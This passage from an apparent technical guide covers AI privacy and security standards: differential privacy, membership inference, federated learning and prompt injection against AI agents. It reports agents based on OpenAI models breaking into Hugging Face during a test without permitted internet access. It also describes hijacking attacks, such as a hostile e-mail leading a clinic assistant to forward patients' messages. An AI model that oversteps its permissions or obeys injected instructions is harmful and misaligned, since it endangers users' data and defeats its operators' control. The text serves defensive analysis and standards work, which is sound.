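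ETSI's *Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024), a Technical Report, recommends collecting and processing less data, because data that a developer never collects cannot leak. It also recommends encryption, access controls and regular audits of access logs. Removing duplicates from the training data also helps. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that language models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

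Keeping less data weakens the defences against poisoning, however. A developer that deletes its training data after each run protects the people in it, but can no longer trace a backdoor to its source or retrain without the poisoned records. EN 304 223 requires deletion when a model is retired or transferred, and otherwise leaves the decision to the developer. One compromise is to keep only the data's addresses, dates and hashes, which would still let the developer look up a reported attack.

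### The differential privacy guarantee

All these measures make particular attacks harder. Differential privacy is different because it limits every attack on the data, including those that nobody has invented yet. It applies to a program that involves chance, such as a statistic with random noise added or the training of a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set of possible outputs S,

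Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

A survey technique from the 1960s shows how this works. A clinic asks patients whether they use illegal drugs, and each patient secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the patient answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is only limited evidence that a patient uses drugs, but the clinic can still estimate how many patients do. If 400 of 1,000 patients say "yes", about 300 probably use drugs, because 300 users would give about 225 of those answers and the 700 others about 175.

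The guarantee limits an attacker's chance of being right. An attacker who considers two possibilities equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the output can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker can be right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This maximum probability is lower if the attacker initially gives the correct possibility much lower odds.

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from 1 in 1,000 |
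|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 74.9% |

For an attacker who starts at even odds, the guarantee limits accuracy to slightly better than chance at ε = 0.1 but provides almost no protection at ε = 8.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures. A program that published each person's record in full with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 0.001, it would expose about 1,000 of them, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. If δ were one in a billion, the program would probably expose nobody.

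Accuracy depends on the size of the dataset. A hospital publishing a count can add noise with an average size of 1/ε, because one patient changes the count by at most 1. At ε = 0.1, the published number is off by about 10 on average. This hardly matters for a count of 12,000 patients with high blood pressure, but it makes a count of 12 patients with a rare disease useless.

Accuracy also depends on who adds the noise. In the coin survey, patients add it themselves before the clinic sees their answers, and the estimate of 300 users has a typical error of about 27. If the patients trusted the clinic with their true answers, it could add noise to the total instead and publish the result at the same ε with a typical error of just over 1. However, someone could then steal the true answers from the clinic.

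Differential privacy limits only what someone can learn because a particular person took part in a study. It does not prevent conclusions about groups. If a study finds that smokers often develop lung disease, an insurer can apply this to any smoker, including one who refused to take part.

### What can go wrong with a privacy claim

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST SP 800-226, is for organisations that have to judge claims about differential privacy. NIST released a draft in December 2023 and completed the guide in March 2025. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy cannot support that promise, because every useful value of the privacy parameter ε leaves some risk. A claim that a product uses differential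 privacy also means little until the vendor states the parameters and what exactly they protect.

Near and colleagues arrange the elements of a privacy guarantee as a pyramid, in which each level depends on those below it. The top level contains direct measures of privacy, such as ε. The levels below contain factors that can undermine the guarantee, and the bottom contains underlying conditions, such as how the organisation collects its data. A company can therefore advertise an excellent ε and still protect people badly if the lower levels are weak.

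The unit of privacy, meaning the amount of data that the guarantee hides, is the easiest part to misread. It may be one person, one record, one purchase or one day of activity. If the X-ray company trains with ε = 0.5 for each image, an attacker who starts at even odds can be right about a single image at most 62% of the time. But a patient with 20 images in the set has a combined ε of 10, which raises the limit to 99.995%. The company can avoid this by limiting the number of images it uses from each patient, or by measuring privacy per patient from the start. Two products with the same ε are comparable only if they use the same unit.

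Repeated releases cause a similar problem because privacy losses add up. A hospital that publishes new statistics every week at ε = 0.1 can reach a total of 5.2 after a year. An attacker who starts at even odds has at most a 52.5% chance of guessing correctly after one release, but up to 99.5% after a year of them. An organisation therefore needs to set a fixed total, called a privacy budget, count every release against it, and stop when it is used up.

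The software can also fail to do what the mathematics assumes. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and some early programs produced noise whose last digits revealed the true value. The time a program takes to answer can also reveal information. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, attacked a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the real value was at least 2.79. An attacker who starts at even odds can be right at most 55% of the time when ε is 0.21, but up to 94% of the time when it is 2.79. Neither the developers nor their customers could have noticed such an error from the model's ordinary performance.

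Differential privacy protects what an organisation publishes but doesn't secure the original data. If the X-ray company leaves its training images on an unprotected server, no value of ε will protect them. Even a company with a perfect privacy proof still needs to meet EN 304 223's ordinary requirements on access to data.

### Why a large ε can go with little measured leakage

Developers often find that membership inference barely works against models trained with ε = 8, although that guarantee would allow an attacker to be almost certain whether a record was in the training data. The main reason is that ε limits privacy loss in the worst case. The proof assumes an attacker who knows every other record and targets the most exposed one. In the usual analysis of model training, this attacker also sees every intermediate version of the model, whereas real attackers normally see only the finished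 model's answers. The method for adding up privacy losses during training may also overestimate the total.

The ceiling and the average can also differ for a mathematical reason. Suppose a program raises an alarm with a probability of 1% if a certain person is in the data, and with a probability 2,981 times smaller if not, which gives it an ε of 8. An attacker who guesses "in" after an alarm and "out" otherwise will be right only 50.5% of the time, because the alarm almost never sounds. But when it sounds, the attacker can be 99.97% sure that the person is in the data.

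Average success is a poor measure of safety, because an attack that is useless for 99 people out of 100 may identify the last one with near certainty. Researchers therefore also report how many members of the training set an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

Some critics cite such results to argue that strong privacy settings are often unnecessary, because they reduce accuracy and protect against attackers who do not exist. This is reasonable where the data are not very sensitive and only trusted staff can query the model. However, measured leakage is only a lower limit, because a better attack may find more. A developer who chooses ε = 8 based on today's attacks has given up much of the protection against future ones, and cannot withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

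### Membership inference on large language models

Large language models are usually trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, so a single document should leave a weak trace. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on the Pythia models, whose training text is public. On models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the attacks did barely better than guessing in most settings.

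Earlier papers had reported much better results, but many of them used text from before the model's training as members and text from afterwards as non-members. An attack could then succeed by recognising dates and recent events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple classifiers that never looked at the model could beat the published attacks on such tests. A fair test has to draw members and non-members at random from the same source.

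Poor results from membership inference attacks could still mean that the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore used the compute-intensive method with reference models. They trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on more than 20 billion tokens of web text, producing many models that differed only in which documents they had trained on. The attack did better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Many classifications of individual documents were also unstable. Because training involves randomness, retraining a model on similar data could change a document's classification from "member" to "non-member", and some classifications were no more reliable than chance.

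Membership inference would do little to help a writer prove that a company trained on a particular article. But the company can't conclude from the attack's low average success rate that its model is private. Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of exact passages from ChatGPT, and a low average does not protect the people whose details appeared in them. The low rate also applies to initial training on huge amounts of text, whereas a hospital that fine-tunes a model on 2,000 patient letters, going through them ten times, creates far better conditions for an attacker.

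### Training a model privately

The standard method for differentially private training changes the usual procedure in a few places. *Privacy in machine learning* describes the two central changes as clipping gradients and adding random noise, and notes that the common software libraries support the method. In each step, the developer:

1. picks a random batch of training examples;
2. computes the gradient, the direction in which the model should change, separately for each example;
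3. clips every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can pull harder than the others;
4. adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit;
5. divides by the batch size and updates the model;
6. records the privacy loss and stops when the budget runs out.

If the limit is 1, the developer divides a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so it stays as it is. Unusual records tend to produce the longest gradients and are also the most at risk of being memorised. Clipping limits how much these records influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

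Large models are difficult to train this way because the noise affects every parameter. If a model has a million parameters and the noise on each has a typical size of 1, the total length of the noise is about 1,000. Dividing by a batch size of 100 reduces this to about 10, but the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, so the noise is roughly ten or more times as large. With a batch of 10,000 examples, the noise shrinks to about 0.1, and the model can learn. Private training therefore works best with large batches, which require a lot of data and computing power.

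Adding up the privacy loss over many training steps takes some care. Suppose a step would have an ε of 1 if it were certain to use a given record. If the step picks each record with a probability of only 1%, its ε drops to about 0.017, since the record probably wasn't used. Over 10,000 steps, simple addition gives a total of 170, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. But the losses are partly random and tend to partly cancel out. A tighter theorem that accounts for this gives a total of about 12 with a δ of one in a million, and newer methods give even lower totals. A better calculation can therefore lower the stated ε without any change to the model.

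In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google trained it with differential privacy from the beginning, rather than only during fine-tuning. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of training passages, it found no sign that the model had memorised the next 50.

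Google likens VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scores about 11%, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scores about 40%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores are about 26% and 38%, and guessing would give about 25%. The two models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so privacy protection doesn't account for the whole gap. A large drop on trivia is still to be expected, because many such facts occur in only a few documents and the training method is designed to keep the model from learning anything that depends on a single document.

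Because the guarantee applies to each sequence separately, it also protects people less when their information appears in several. An ε of 2 caps an attacker at 88% for one sequence, but a document five sequences long has an ε of 10, which raises the cap to almost 100%. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no protection. Google acknowledges that the model can learn information that many sequences contain.

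A company with sensitive data may not have to accept the full loss of accuracy that private training can cause. The X-ray company could start with an image model trained on public photographs in the ordinary way, and use private training only for the hospital images. The model could already recognise shapes, so it would have less to learn from noisy updates. The privacy guarantee would cover the patients but not the people in the public photographs.

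### Federated learning

The X-ray company could also leave the images in the six hospitals and use federated learning, which works in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model further on its own images.
3. It sends back the changes to the model, without the images.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more images, and starts the next round.

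With federated learning, nobody has to build a central database that a thief could copy all at once, and each hospital keeps control of its records. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a paper from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends the approach particularly where sensitive data or legal rules make central storage impractical, and mentions health care among its uses.

But the changes to the model contain information about the data. Suppose a hospital trains a simple model to predict a number from a patient's age and a blood value. When the model trains on a single patient, the gradient for each weight equals the model's error times the matching measurement, and the gradient for the constant equals the error. If the hospital sends gradients of −31 and −0.9 for the weights and −0.5 for the constant, the server can divide the first two by the third to get the patient's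 exact age, 62, and blood value, 1.8. Averaging over many patients and using deep networks both make the data harder to recover, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from the gradients of small batches.

The hospitals can hide their individual changes with secure aggregation. In the simplest version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. The server sees two meaningless numbers, but their sum is correct. This protects each hospital's change from the server, but if five of the six hospitals pool their changes, they can subtract them from the total to find the sixth hospital's change. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to detect, because the server can no longer check whether one hospital's changes look suspicious.

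Even perfect secrecy during training does not protect the finished model. It has learned from the same images as a centrally trained model, so users can attack it in the same ways. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), published by the UK government, states that federated learning does not keep personal information out of the output, and suggests combining it with differential privacy. The ICO's *Federated learning*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the same advice and adds that noise works better when the dataset contains many people. The amount of noise needed also depends on whether it must hide a patient or a whole hospital. Hiding one patient among thousands may be practical, but hiding one hospital among six would take so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing.

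IEEE 3652.1-2020 is a guide to the architecture of federated learning. It describes the types of federated learning, the situations that suit each type and how to evaluate performance, taking privacy, security and legal requirements into account. Its suggestions are not binding. IEEE 2830-2021 is a standard for shared machine learning inside protected hardware, which hides the data from the computer's owner. Like federated learning, this hardware protects the data during training but does not limit what the finished model reveals.

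ETSI's privacy report is less careful, listing federated learning with differential privacy as a "data anonymization" technique even though it has a section on attacks against federated learning. Federated learning is not equivalent to differential privacy, because it changes where the data are held but does not limit what the model reveals about them. A hospital that took "anonymization" literally could release a federated model as if it contained no personal information, and skip the membership inference tests that would show otherwise.

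## Prompt injection and AI agents

A language model can also leak data that it never trained on. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection to extract the contents of an inbox that the model has permission to read. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it protects only the training data.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

An application that summarises e-mail gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the e-mail as one sequence of tokens. Special markers usually separate the parts, but the model processes the markers and the e-mail with the same calculations. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than instructions in the e-mail, but unusual wording can overcome this tendency.

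Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the data separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. Current language models have no such separation. They also have to understand the data to be useful. To summarise an e-mail that asks for a call before Friday, a model has to recognise the request. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in the data, for example when asking it to do everything on a list e-mailed by a manager. A rule to ignore all instructions in e-mails would make this impossible.

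A successful injection in a chatbot without tools mostly changes what the user reads, but a hijacked AI agent can do more damage. A 2026 notice from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. When the model writes a request to send a message, the scaffolding sends it. An attacker who hijacks the agent can therefore use all its tools, with whatever permissions its owner has granted. Agents also open web pages and files without being told to, which exposes them to more untrusted text. They can take many steps before anyone checks.

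### What the European standards ask for

ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction to EN 304 223 but in none of the provisions. Several of them still apply to it:

| Measure | Provision | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess their risk | 5.1.2-6 | shall |
| Manage the risk from functions that the model has but the system does not need | 5.1.3-1.2 | shall |
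| Build and verify technical measures for human oversight, where it serves to control a risk | 5.1.4-3 | shall |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts | 5.2.4-3 | should |
| Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system | 5.2.5-4.1 | should |
| Log the actions of the system and its users | 5.4.2-1 | shall |
| Monitor the system's internal states where this helps against threats | 5.4.2-3 | should |

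Provision 5.1.2-6 is the most useful, because it works even if the model follows injected instructions. An assistant that only sorts e-mail does not need permission to send any, and without that permission no injection can make it send one. However, the provision ties permissions to the product's functions, which developers decide. If a company sells an assistant that can write to anyone, it can argue that the assistant needs unlimited permission to send. ETSI also requires a risk assessment of the permissions but sets no limit on the risk.

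The log of system prompts helps against someone who gets into the settings and rewrites the developer's instructions. An injection would not appear in this log because it leaves those instructions unchanged. The log of actions would show the message that a hijacked assistant sent, but only after it was sent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection. In such monitoring, a hijacked e-mail assistant looks the same as one working normally.

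Clause 10.6 of the draft prEN 18282 covers threats to generative models, including large language models. It starts partway down page 35 and the next clause starts on page 36, so it can hardly be longer than a page. The four clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks fill about ten pages, and each has five headings, from "prevent" to "control", that clause 10.6 lacks. Poisoning, adversarial attacks and confidentiality also each have their own testing clause. Prompt injection does not, although a provider could include it in the "composite and red-team testing" of clause 11.8.

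The imbalance probably comes from Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which lists the older attacks but not prompt injection. A provider could fill part of the gap with the other clauses. CEN and CENELEC define model evasion as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. But their definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, which a paragraph of hostile instructions is not. The evasion clause may therefore have been written with altered images in mind.

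### Two ways to protect an e-mail assistant

Suppose a clinic has an AI assistant that reads patients' e-mail, looks up their records and sends replies. An attacker sends an e-mail that looks like an appointment request but contains an instruction to forward other patients' messages to an outside address. This example shows what the two main types of defence can do.

*Training and filtering.* The model's supplier can train it to ignore instructions in documents when they conflict with the developer's. CAISI mentions this approach, called an instruction hierarchy, among the newer ways to secure agents. The clinic can add a filter, often a second model, that checks each e-mail for signs of injection before the assistant reads it. Both measures can stop crude attacks without restricting what the assistant can do for patients, but they only make a successful attack less likely. If each attempt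 had an independent 99% chance of being stopped, an attacker who sent 100 e-mails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

*Restricted design.* The clinic can also design for a model that will sometimes follow hostile instructions, as NIST's taxonomy suggests:

1. The software picks one e-mail and finds the patient whose address matches the sender's.
2. A model without tools reads the e-mail and returns a category from a fixed list, such as "appointment" or "prescription", and a date if there is one.
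3. Ordinary code rejects any answer that does not have this form.
4. The code fills in a template and sends it to the address in the patient's record.

An attacker who completely controls the model in step 2 can only make it return a wrong category or date, because the model never receives the other patients' messages and cannot send anything.

| What the attacker wants | Training and filtering | Restricted design |
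|---|---|---|
| Get other patients' messages | Stop familiar wording but may miss new wording | Stops it |
| Have the clinic send a patient a fraudulent link | Stop familiar wording but may miss new wording | Stops it as long as all replies are templates |
| Have a routine request treated as urgent | May stop it | Does not stop it, because the model chooses the category |
| Cancel someone's appointment with a forged sender address | Do not stop it, because the e-mail looks like a normal request | Stops it only if the patient has to confirm |

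The restricted design protects the records better, but it makes the assistant much less useful because it cannot answer an unusual question or forward a referral to a new specialist. The clinic could instead let a model write its own replies, give it only the record of the patient concerned, and have the software choose the recipient. Other patients' data would still be safe, but an attacker who forged a patient's address could make the clinic send that patient false medical advice.

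The design's security also depends on the rules around it. If patients can change their address on file by e-mail, an attacker can change the address first and then ask for the records.

Staff could approve the riskier actions, such as sending a message to a new address. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, discussed the use of agents with existing accounts and permissions. NIST warned that people who get too many approval requests start to accept them without reading, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about the post from @IT. One alternative is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance and the agent may not exceed.

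Coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests, according to figures from the security company BeyondTrust reported in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. A user who had to approve every command would face about ten approvals per request on average. BeyondTrust sells products for controlling such access, so it has an interest in the problem, but the clinic should still reserve approvals for a few serious actions.

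### How often attacks on agents succeed

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST released in January 2025, tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent received a legitimate task from a user and came across text written to make it do something else, such as send a security code to a stranger. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

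This model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for it. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's "Workspace" environment and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which simulate banking, travel and the messaging service Slack.

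A skilled team achieved the 81% with its best attack on one model, now two years old, in a simulation, so the figure does not predict how often real attackers succeed. The difference between the two figures is more informative, because the model would have seemed fairly safe if tested only against existing attacks. The new attacks were adaptive attacks, which had already exposed many weak defences for image classifiers.

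Average figures can also hide serious risks. Across five attacker tasks, the success rate averaged 57% but varied widely. The attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. They succeeded less often at a complicated task that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom, but a successful attack of this kind would do great harm.

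When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others needed only a few more attempts. Repeated attempts matter for the clinic because anyone can send it 25 e-mails at almost no cost.

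CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the first study, reports similar results from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so even a fairly safe model could fail once. It would still be far safer than one that failed a thousand times, and CAISI reports that the models differed sharply. More capable models were not consistently safer, so an organisation that wants a safe agent has to compare security results as well as general performance.

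Some attacks worked on many models. Attacks that defeated more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a well-defended model and reuse it against a less popular one that nobody has attacked before.

Both studies measured how well models resisted hijacking, not how well a restricted design like the clinic's would withstand it. CAISI listed testing defences as future work. The results still strengthen the case for restricted designs, because these do not depend on the model resisting every attempt.

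### NIST's work on agent standards and identity

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a Mondaq article for business lawyers, lists the initiative's three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. NIST plans to issue voluntary guidelines, like its control overlays for agents, so the article goes too far in claiming that the launch turns agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation".

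In the same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. Its premise is that an agent should have its own identity in an organisation's systems instead of working under a shared account. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked whether this identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's credentials. NIST also asked for ways to prevent and limit prompt injection. The paper excluded systems that only look up documents or consist only of a language model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

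If the clinic's assistant logged in as a receptionist, the records would show its messages as hers. It would also have all her permissions, perhaps including access to every patient's file. With its own identity, the assistant could instead receive a credential that opens one patient's file and expires after ten minutes. Standards for online access, such as OAuth 2.0, already support short-lived, limited credentials.

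A separate identity does not prevent prompt injection. A hijacked agent presents its genuine credential, so a system that only checks who is asking will let it in. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, because the attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. The credential limits the damage to one file and ten minutes, and the log helps the clinic find out what happened.

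The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape ten design principles. Booth (2026) published them on NIST's blog on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when more is at stake. The agent should also be unable to alter the record of its own actions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

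The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it attempts. Fixed rules outside the model determine whether each request is allowed, so clever wording cannot create an exception. The ordinary code in the clinic's restricted design works the same way.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with detailed examples. Until then, developers have no tested way to meet all the principles.

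### When an agent exceeds its authority without an attacker

CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against attempts by "malicious third parties" to alter a system's behaviour or compromise its security. Someone who sends the clinic a hostile e-mail is such a third party. But an agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked.

In July 2026, agents based on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and should have had no internet access. According to Lebanon24, OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

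Hugging Face was the victim of a cyberattack, but no third party had manipulated the agents, so it is unclear whether prEN 18282 would cover a similar failure in a high-risk system. A provider might treat the failure as a model flaw, which has its own clause. The draft's definition of a cybersecurity incident does not mention attackers, but it covers harm to the AI system or its assets, which do not include another company's servers.

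The definition is limited in this way because it follows the AI Act's description of cybersecurity, and because CEN and CENELEC leave human oversight to other standards. A provider who meets all those standards might well control its agents adequately. But a provider who uses prEN 18282 to list the threats to an agent could overlook the possibility that the agent causes harm by itself.

EN 304 223's limit on permissions applies whatever the cause of an agent's misbehavior, and the standard requires systems to withstand "AI system failure" as well as attacks. CAISI's request for information goes further by explicitly listing uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives as a security risk.

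On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction from anyone. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The US document therefore leaves out prompt injection, which the European draft covers best, and focuses on uninstructed actions, which the draft covers least clearly.

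The voluntary practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA include strict lists of permitted network connections, shutdown procedures and hidden markers that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also test these controls before relying on them. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this focus leaves the victims of rogue agents exposed.

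BeyondTrust has criticised the definition because investigators often do not know at the start of an incident why the agent acted. If the clinic's staff discover that the assistant has sent 40 patients' messages to an unknown address, they may need days to find out whether an instruction in an e-mail caused this. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is nevertheless considering a similar division in its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

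Whether an attacker or the assistant's own mistake was the cause, the clinic would first revoke the assistant's credentials and block its access to the mailbox, since shutting down one computer may not stop an agent that works through several online services. Limiting the assistant's permissions would also help in both cases. If it can write only to addresses on file, the messages stay in the clinic. A filter for hostile e-mails would help only against an attacker.

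## Testing, certification and uptake

Before the X-ray company can claim that its classifier complies with a standard, someone has to decide whether the defences are good enough. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets stated requirements. If the requirement is to publish a hash, the assessor can easily check that the hash is there. If the requirement is to withstand attacks, someone must first decide which attacks to try, what the tester may know about the model, how long the tester may keep trying, and how many successful attacks are too many. If an outsider with one day and no inside knowledge fools a classifier 2% of the time, a specialist with the model file and a month might fool it far more often.

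### The tests in prEN 18282

Clause 11 of the draft prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, is about three pages long. It lists separate tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and "model or algorithm exploitation", as well as composite tests and red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and choose their own methods. One heading covers life cycle triggers, presumably the events after which a provider has to test. The free preview shows only this clause's headings, so a supplier has to buy the draft to find out how strict the tests are and who sets the pass mark.

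The X-ray company could fill the four main headings like this (the details are again invented):

| Test | What the tester does | Result to compare with a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Plants X-rays with a trigger in a copy of the training data, runs the usual cleaning and retrains | How many planted images survive, and how often the trigger then works |
| Adversarial | Alters X-rays of collapsed lungs, knowing about the company's blur check | Share that the classifier rates as normal without raising a flag |
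| Confidentiality | Runs membership inference with reference models | Share of training patients found while wrongly flagging one outsider in 1,000 |
| Red team | Spends two weeks with the access that an outside clinic has | Whether the team can delay a sick patient by more than an hour |

The poisoning test needs a new training run, so it examines the company's procedures rather than the classifier on sale. It shows whether the company would catch an attack like the tester's, but not whether someone has already poisoned that classifier.

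The company also has to decide how much to assume an attacker knows. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the secret keys. The company's model file may be secret too, but the company built the classifier from a freely available image model, which an attacker can download and use to develop attacks. Testing only with queries, as if the attacker knew nothing about the model, would therefore make the test too easy.

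Even a numerical pass mark can be disputed. Suppose the company accepts a success rate of up to 5% for altered images, and the tester succeeds with 20 of 500 X-rays, or 4%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%. The company has passed if the limit applies to the measured rate, but not if it has to show that the true rate is below 5%. With 80 successes in 2,000 X-rays, the measured rate would still be 4%, but the upper end of the range would drop to just under 5%. A standard that doesn't specify which rate its limit applies to favours companies that run small tests.

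In the scope of prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC promise objective criteria, but in the introduction they state that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks and aims at "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation". Passing therefore means that somebody has judged the system's remaining risk acceptable.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, uses another kind of pass mark. Its evaluators look for working attacks and score each by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A product fails if any working attack scores below a set threshold. The test therefore measures how much effort a successful attack takes instead of how often attacks succeed, which suits AI models better in one respect. If an attack fails on 96% of X-rays, a dishonest clinic with thousands of them can still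 pick one from the other 4%. But the result still depends on the evaluators' skill, because they can score only the attacks they find.

### ETSI's documents on testing

Principle 9 of EN 304 223 requires developers to test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, but only recommends using independent testers. ETSI refers readers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the standard. That specification was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the UK technology trade association techUK.

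Much of TS 104 216 should be straightforward to write, because an assessor can check an inventory, read the logs or ask to see a backup restored. The provision that systems withstand attacks is harder because it is vague. Unless TS 104 216 adds a list of attacks and a success rate, developers will keep choosing their own pass mark.

TR 103 910, a report from ETSI's committee on testing methods, covers test types, items to test and quality criteria for machine-learning systems. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, dates it to February 2025 in its list of standards, *Certification and evaluation*. Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German institute that chairs the responsible working group, says the report also covers robustness, bias, security and testing throughout a system's life. As a Technical Report, it sets no pass mark, so users need to take one from elsewhere.

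Another ETSI report, TR 104 066, covers security testing and discusses two problems familiar from ordinary software testing. One is the test oracle, the rule by which a tester recognises a wrong output. The rule is simple for a slightly altered X-ray, because the answer should match the one for the original. It is harder to define for an e-mail assistant, because the same message can have many good summaries. A tester can avoid this difficulty by planting an invented patient's record in the system and checking whether any of it appears where it should not.

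The other problem is judging when a tester has done enough. Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code, and the faults lie in the learned parameters. A tester can instead count the kinds of attack tried, the kinds of input covered and the hours spent, but none of these shows that few weaknesses remain.

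### Continuous assessment

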